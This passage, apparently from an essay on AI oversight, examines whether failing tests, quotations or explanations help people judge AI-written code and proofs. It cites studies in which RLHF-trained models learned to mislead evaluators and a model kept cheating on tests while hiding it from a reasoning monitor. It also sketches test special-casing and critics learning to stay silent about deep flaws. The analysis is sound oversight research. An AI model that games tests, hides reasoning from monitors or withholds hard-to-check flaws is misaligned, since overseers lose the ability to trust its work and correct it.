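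One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the expected result is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the result correctly said it should pass, but when programmers had to supply the result themselves, half of them wrote 3. Letting the critic propose the expected result might therefore help, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly proposed 3. In the later study of assertions, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect ones.

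Some of the improvement came from the tool removing faulty programs, rather than from better judgement. Still, the failures without tests show why a ready-made witness is useful. On one task, three programmers who had only the five programs chose a wrong one. One of them hadn't run any code, and the other two had written tests that didn't expose the bug.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tried a different kind of evidence. Their editor shows the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the programmer edits. Seventeen people judged AI-written suggestions for two tasks, eight with this display and nine with an ordinary button to run the program. In each task, three people failed to judge the suggestions correctly, all in the group without the display.

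That sounds decisive, but the numbers are small. There are 680 ways to choose three people out of 17. In 84 of them all three come from the group of nine, and in 56 all three come from the group of eight. If the display made no difference, the chance that all three failures would fall in the same group would therefore be

(84 + 56) / 680 = 20.6%.

One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if there was a tie, to return the pair that comes first alphabetically. Three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. Two of them had run it on an input with a tie, but neither compared the wrong output with the expected result. One of these two had also relied on a comment in the code saying that it resolved ties alphabetically. The display may have helped the other group because it showed the intermediate counts, where a tie is easier to see.

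These two programming experiments show that tests help people more than reading the code does, at least on short programs. Neither experiment included a group that read an explanation of the bugs, so they don't compare evidence with explanation.

### What these results leave open about deep flaws

A quotation is weaker evidence than a counterexample. If a program returns 3 where the evaluator knows the result should be 0, the program is wrong. A quotation that contradicts a sentence doesn't prove the sentence wrong, because the source could be mistaken, out of date or about something else. The program that checked quotations in the Google DeepMind experiment could confirm that a quotation was on the web page, but not that the page was reliable.

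Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources and told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Many people still tried to judge reliability from the format or language, and some found a document more credible because it contained statistics. So people who are given a quotation still need to know which sources to believe. Warren and colleagues also warn that a system could persuade people by quoting selectively, which would be harder to notice in long documents. Counterexamples are less open to this, because a valid counterexample remains valid whatever the critic leaves out. The results for quotations may therefore understate how much stronger evidence can help people judge.

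The flaws in these experiments were also mostly shallow. Anyone who reads English can compare a sentence about strawberries with a figure for vitamin C, and practice alone raised raters' accuracy by almost seven points. The help mainly saved people the work of searching. None of these experiments compared explanations with evidence on flaws that evaluators lacked the concepts to confirm. The CriticGPT experiment included harder bugs, but gave raters a description of each one.

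The results may not carry over to deep flaws. A wrong explanation may mislead people even more when they can't follow it, but evidence can also lose its value if they can't tell what it proves. In the operator theory dispute, a textbook quotation would show that the two norms differ, but not which one the theorem needs.

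## What is lost when a flaw is shown but not understood, or cannot be shown at all?

An evaluator who runs the failing input on the binary search learns that the program is wrong, which is enough to reject it, but someone who understands the overflow knows much more.

Someone who understands the cause of a flaw knows where else to look for it. Merge sort, a standard way of sorting a list, splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Many versions find the halfway point with the same `(lo + hi) / 2` as the faulty search, and fail on long lists for the same reason. Anyone who knows the cause can search a whole library for that expression in a minute. The witness, which is one array and one search, gives no reason to suspect the sorting code.

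They also know what a repair has to do. A lazy programmer, or a model trained to pass the test, could silence the witness by adding

`if (lo == 1500000000 && hi == 2000000000) return 2000000000;`

The failing input now gives the expected result, and almost every other long search is as broken as before. The evaluator can catch this by changing the input slightly, but an honest repair can go wrong too. Suppose the programmer halves the two positions before adding them, as `lo / 2 + hi / 2`. The sum can no longer overflow, and the search on the failing input correctly returns 2,000,000,000. But whole-number division drops remainders, so when both positions are 1, the midpoint is 0. A search for 3 in the two-element list [1, 3] then never ends, because it moves `lo` to 1, looks at element 0 again, and moves `lo` to 1 again.

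A single crash also puts only a lower limit on the harm. With the explanation, the evaluator can work out that a search of a whole array fails only if it has more than about 1.07 billion elements, which matters to a company that indexes web pages but not to a shop with 50,000 products. Unlike running a crash, the explanation also prepares the evaluator to recognize similar flaws, such as the one in the file reader that tests `offset + length > size`.

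An evaluator who doesn't understand a flaw therefore doesn't learn how general it is, what causes it, how to fix it, or how severe it is, and doesn't become more skilled at evaluating. How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who scores answers for training may need only the verdict, while someone who maintains the program needs most of the rest.

### Pass, fail and how much is wrong

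Automatic tests show whether code passes, but not how serious its flaws are. A small comparison in *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much such a verdict leaves out. METR's researchers had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions in full and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

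| Problem found by reading | 4 submissions that passed the tests | 11 that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code | 50% | 64% |

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission usable, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed. The 11 that failed would therefore need about

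(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11 = 48 minutes.

On these figures, "pass" and "fail" overstate the difference between the two groups, which were 22 minutes apart and both closer to finished than a blank page. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its staff made them without the projects' developers.

In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 fixes by people, all of which the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of those. METR treated that rate as the ceiling and, after adjusting for it, found that about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were only badly written, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve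 the reported problem.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes the gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but reached the same success rate only on tasks that take about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than its other results. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, so the study didn't measure how well they would have done after a maintainer's first round of comments.

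An evaluator's understanding may also be unreliable. Maintainers approved only 68% of changes that their own projects had already accepted, even though they rated the average one as 90% of the way to being mergeable. They used their understanding to find faults that no test covered, but another maintainer might have let some of those faults through.

### Skill for the next case

People learn to find faults partly by struggling with them, so help that removes the struggle could leave an evaluator less able to judge the next answer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a version of this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had not used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone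 took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010), which is about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of how people used the assistant. Twelve people mostly let it write or repair the code, and their groups averaged under 40% on the quiz. The four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged 65% or more. The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may reflect curiosity they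 already had.

The people without AI met more errors and resolved them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think that is why they became better at debugging. An error message is evidence without an explanation, so this result doesn't favour explanations over bare evidence. A critic that gives the evaluator a failing input and leaves the diagnosis to them may do less harm to their skill than one that diagnoses and repairs everything. This is a guess about evaluators, because the experiment had no critic and the quiz came straight after the tasks.

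Mathematicians have the same concern about their own training. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, who says that the effort of solving a problem is what teaches you, and compares AI solutions to gym machines that lift the weights for you.

### Proofs that computers have checked and nobody understands

The argument in mathematics goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof lists 1,834 patterns. Any map that needed a fifth colour would have to contain one of them, but the smallest such map could not contain any. According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, a person can check that the list is complete, but ruling out the patterns takes too long by hand, so confidence in the theorem rests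 partly on the computer program that did it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become an empirical subject, in which running a program is a kind of experiment. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that nobody has since found a proof that a person can check without a computer.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston thought that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. In his view, people knew the theorem was true but still wanted to understand why. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and find that the list isn't what they wanted. His explanation doesn't cover everyone, since Tymoczko's worry was about the kind of evidence, but it fits Paul Erdős. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes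 Erdős as saying in 1991 that he would be happier with a computer-free proof but would accept this one, since "beggars cannot be choosers".

The AI proofs of 2026 have revived the dispute on a larger scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a 166-page paper and Lean code. The result is a kind of counterexample, a smooth fluid flow that breaks down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several mathematicians accept that it is probably correct, since the Lean code compiles. But James Maynard of Oxford had found it very hard to extract any understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he expects it to be useful after serious rewriting. These reactions came after two weeks, which is a short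 time to judge a proof of that length.

The loss here is much like the loss of generality in the binary search. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, told NPR that real insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. A certificate showing only that one flow breaks down doesn't supply those tools.

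AI help doesn't have to produce this result. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI and Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), an essay by a mathematician alarmed by the affair, recounts that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone. Thurston describes mathematics at its best in this way. He writes that one specialist can often pass on an important proof to another in the same subfield in minutes, while many listeners at an ordinary talk for a mixed audience may be lost within the first five minutes.

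In November a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They checked that about a million lines of Lean stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages of ordinary argument.

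The same month, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper in English. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs within a day, but for a while nobody could follow the proof. Mathematicians are divided over the value of such a proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Hours after the release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal had already signed a declaration complaining of a "severe misalignment" between their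 field and the technology industry, according to Howlett (2026), *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

### Evidence first, understanding later

Scientists have often shown that a prediction was wrong before they understood why. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he reported that Mercury also strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, and he proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

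For 56 years, any observatory could check that Mercury's orbit didn't match the prediction, but astronomers couldn't say whether the fault lay in Newton's theory or in the list of planets. Uranus had shown the same sort of mismatch, for a quite different reason. Astronomers sensibly went on using Newton's theory for nearly everything else. They were also right to take the mismatch in Mercury's orbit seriously before they understood it, since it later became one of the best arguments for Einstein's theory.

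Gamburd considers a similar reply for mathematics, that mathematicians already accept many results they have never checked. He answers that this acceptance is a kind of promissory note, because a reader with enough training could follow the proof. If a proof were too long or too strange for anyone to follow in a lifetime, he says, believing it would be like religious faith in what an authority has revealed.

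The comparison goes too far in one respect. A Lean proof rests on a small checking program that outsiders can run, and several independent programs have now accepted the Riemann proof, so trusting it is much less like taking the word of the company whose model wrote it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but for the Riemann hypothesis that statement is short. Gamburd's point about what certainty leaves out is stronger. He also concedes that people can presumably still read the 166 pages on fluids, so his objection is mainly to proofs that don't exist yet.

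The case for putting evidence first depends on someone later working to understand the flaw. Astronomers studied the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century because they cared about it, but an evaluator who has rejected an answer usually moves on to the next one. A developer can keep the failing inputs and study them afterwards, which isn't possible with a verdict accepted on trust, but somebody has to pay for that work. The AI labs' record in mathematics is not encouraging. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a field flooded with papers that people can barely understand, and mathematicians who fear that secrecy about the details creates an illusion of progress.

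Gamburd expects unreadable proofs to become common, even without malice, because developers reward a model when the proof checker accepts its proof, whether or not anyone can read it. Developers could also reward readability, as in the prover-verifier experiments. But his point applies beyond mathematics to any quality the evaluator can't confirm, including flaws.

### Flaws that survive training

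Some deep flaws have no witness the evaluator can check and would take too long to teach. An evaluator might tolerate such flaws if they were rare and occurred at random. But training could make them more common or less random, because it changes the *policy*, the model that writes the answers.

Suppose a certain kind of flaw is worth 1 to the policy, meaning that it raises the average reward by 1 when nobody notices. It might make a report look more impressive, or let the policy solve an easier problem than the one it was given. If the evaluator confirms the flaw, the policy loses 5. When the probability of confirmation is p, the flaw pays as long as

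1 − 5p > 0, or p < 0.2.

| Probability that the evaluator confirms the flaw | Expected penalty | Gain minus penalty | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | −3.5 | Dropping the flaw |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | Dropping the flaw |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Keeping the flaw |

Suppose a batch of answers has 100 flaws, and the evaluator confirms 80 of them with probability 0.9 each and the other 20 with probability 0.1 each. Before training, it confirms about 72 + 2 = 74 flaws. If training removes the first 80 and leaves the other 20, it confirms about 2. The answers are much better, but the 97% drop in confirmed flaws overstates the improvement, since actual flaws fell by 80%. The evaluator would also miss about 18 of the 20 flaws that remain.

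This selection doesn't create hidden flaws. Their number grows only if the policy replaces some of the flaws it drops with others that are harder to confirm. If it had replaced a quarter of the 80 this way, there would be 40 hidden flaws, of which the evaluator would confirm about 4. The confirmed total would still have fallen by 95%, but the real total by only 60%.

One of the argument's weaker premises is that the flaw earns the policy something. Many flaws are plain mistakes. The overflow in the binary search, for example, brings no reward, so even an occasional penalty of 5 discourages it, though the pressure is nine times weaker at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.9. If the policy doesn't know how to avoid the mistake, the penalty may achieve nothing.

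It also matters that the evaluator seldom penalises sound answers. Let h be the probability that it penalises an answer with the flaw, and a the probability that it penalises one without it. A penalty of c discourages a flaw worth v only if

(h − a) × c > v.

If the chance of confirming the flaw is h = 0.1 and there are no false alarms, raising the penalty from 5 to just over 10 would be enough to deter it. With a 5% false alarm rate the penalty would have to exceed 20, and at 10% no penalty would work, because the evaluator would punish sound answers as often as flawed ones. A harsher penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a better critic. The critic doesn't have to be very good, though, since raising the chance of confirmation from 0.1 to 0.25 is enough to make the flaw in the table lose more than it gains on average.

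The policy doesn't need to know which flaws an evaluator can confirm. Training can find them by trial and error, provided that the policy produces both flaws the evaluator can confirm and flaws it can't, often enough to be rewarded for the difference.

### Whether this has happened

The best-known test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues. They trained language models with ordinary human feedback, without trying to make them deceptive, and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, as the selection argument predicts. The models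 were small by today's standards. The evaluators also worked without help, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good critic would have changed the results.

A later experiment shows that training can remove the sign of a flaw without removing the flaw. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that sometimes cheated to pass tests while being trained on programming tasks. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, so a second model, the monitor, could read the reasoning and report it. When the researchers also penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the first model learned to keep cheating without writing about it, and the monitor then missed most cases.

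METR's follow-up offers a weaker hint from ordinary development. Scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approvals did, as would be expected if developers train their models on faults that tests can catch. But the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and METR finds no reliable difference when it counts only the models that led the field at their release. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 also runs against the pattern, because it was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

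### Reports that programmers dismissed

In the selection argument, the chance that a flaw is confirmed depends on the evaluator as much as on the flaw. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues, 2010) describes how the makers of Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for bugs by reading a program without running it, learned this from their customers. Programmers tended to mark reports they didn't understand as false alarms. After doing this once, they found it easier to do again, and their trust in the tool fell, so they dismissed more of the complicated reports that were true. The company had first thought that better technology would eliminate false alarms, but gave up that idea partly because of this pattern.

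In response, the tool's developer left out checks for concurrency errors for years. These errors arise when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. They were not especially hard to find, but they were hard to explain to many users, and a failure that depends on timing is also difficult to reproduce on demand. The reports therefore omitted a whole class of real flaws because users could neither see them happen nor understand the explanation.

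An AI critic would face similar pressure if its developers trained it on evaluators' verdicts. Suppose it earns 1 for each report that the evaluator confirms and loses 1 for each that the evaluator rejects. Its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is +0.8 for a flaw confirmed nine times in ten and −0.8 for one confirmed one time in ten. The critic does best to keep quiet about the deep flaw. The policy's chance of a penalty then falls from 0.1 to zero, and a flaw that was already worth keeping becomes free. OpenAI's rule for its code reviewer, which subtracts the cost of human verification from the value of a finding, could have this effect too, although it leaves room for a flaw costly enough to justify the effort. A developer could reduce the pressure by not punishing the critic for reports that the evaluator leaves undecided, as long as the critic doesn't then flood the evaluator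 with them.

### Trusting a critic where nobody can check it

The remaining option is to believe the critic and penalise answers on its word alone. The same inequality determines whether this helps. A critic that objects to 60% of answers with a deep flaw and 10% of sound ones gives (0.6 − 0.1) × 5 = 2.5, more than enough to discourage a flaw worth 1. If the critic objects equally often to both, the result is zero. The evaluator therefore has to know which kind of critic it has, but by assumption it can't check the objections to find out.

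An evaluator can try to judge a critic's uncheckable objections by its record on the checkable ones, as Goldman's novice does with the astronomer who predicted the eclipse. Suppose 95 of a critic's 100 checkable reports turned out to be right. A critic that is right 95% of the time about everything is exactly as likely to produce this record as one that is right 95% of the time where the evaluator can check and 50% of the time elsewhere. An evaluator that initially thought the two equally likely should therefore expect the critic to be right on (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5% of the uncheckable reports, and another thousand checks of the same kind wouldn't change that.

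The second critic needn't be dishonest, because uncheckable questions may be harder. The published totals imply that Google DeepMind's fact-checking system was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident and 60.5% of the others. Someone who had measured it only on the confident group would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the rest. The system's own confidence gave a warning there, but a persuasive critic may give none. Training can also make a critic less accurate on uncheckable claims than on checkable ones, because it rewards the critic for being right when claims can be checked and for being believed when they can't.

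A critic's record on checked reports is much better evidence about its unchecked ones when the same method produced both and the critic can't tell which will be checked. If a critic lists 200 suspected overflow bugs and the evaluator tests 20 of them, chosen at random after the list is final, the results are fair evidence about the other 180. Later events can also determine which reports get checked, as when a bug that nobody could confirm in March has caused a crash by June. In both cases the evaluator has to keep the reports it couldn't settle, including the ones it rejected.

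For deep flaws, the evaluator would need specialists to examine a random sample of the reports that it can't judge itself. If the critic were wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 60 sampled reports would all prove right would be

0.95^60 = 4.6%,

so 60 correct reports in a row are reasonable grounds for thinking that it errs less often than that. Sixty specialist reviews are expensive, but they cover every later report of the same kind, at least until someone retrains the critic or the policy. The sample can't include flaws that specialists are also unable to confirm, such as the false step in an obfuscated argument or the judgement that a design will age badly. On those, a record of any length is still a record about other questions.
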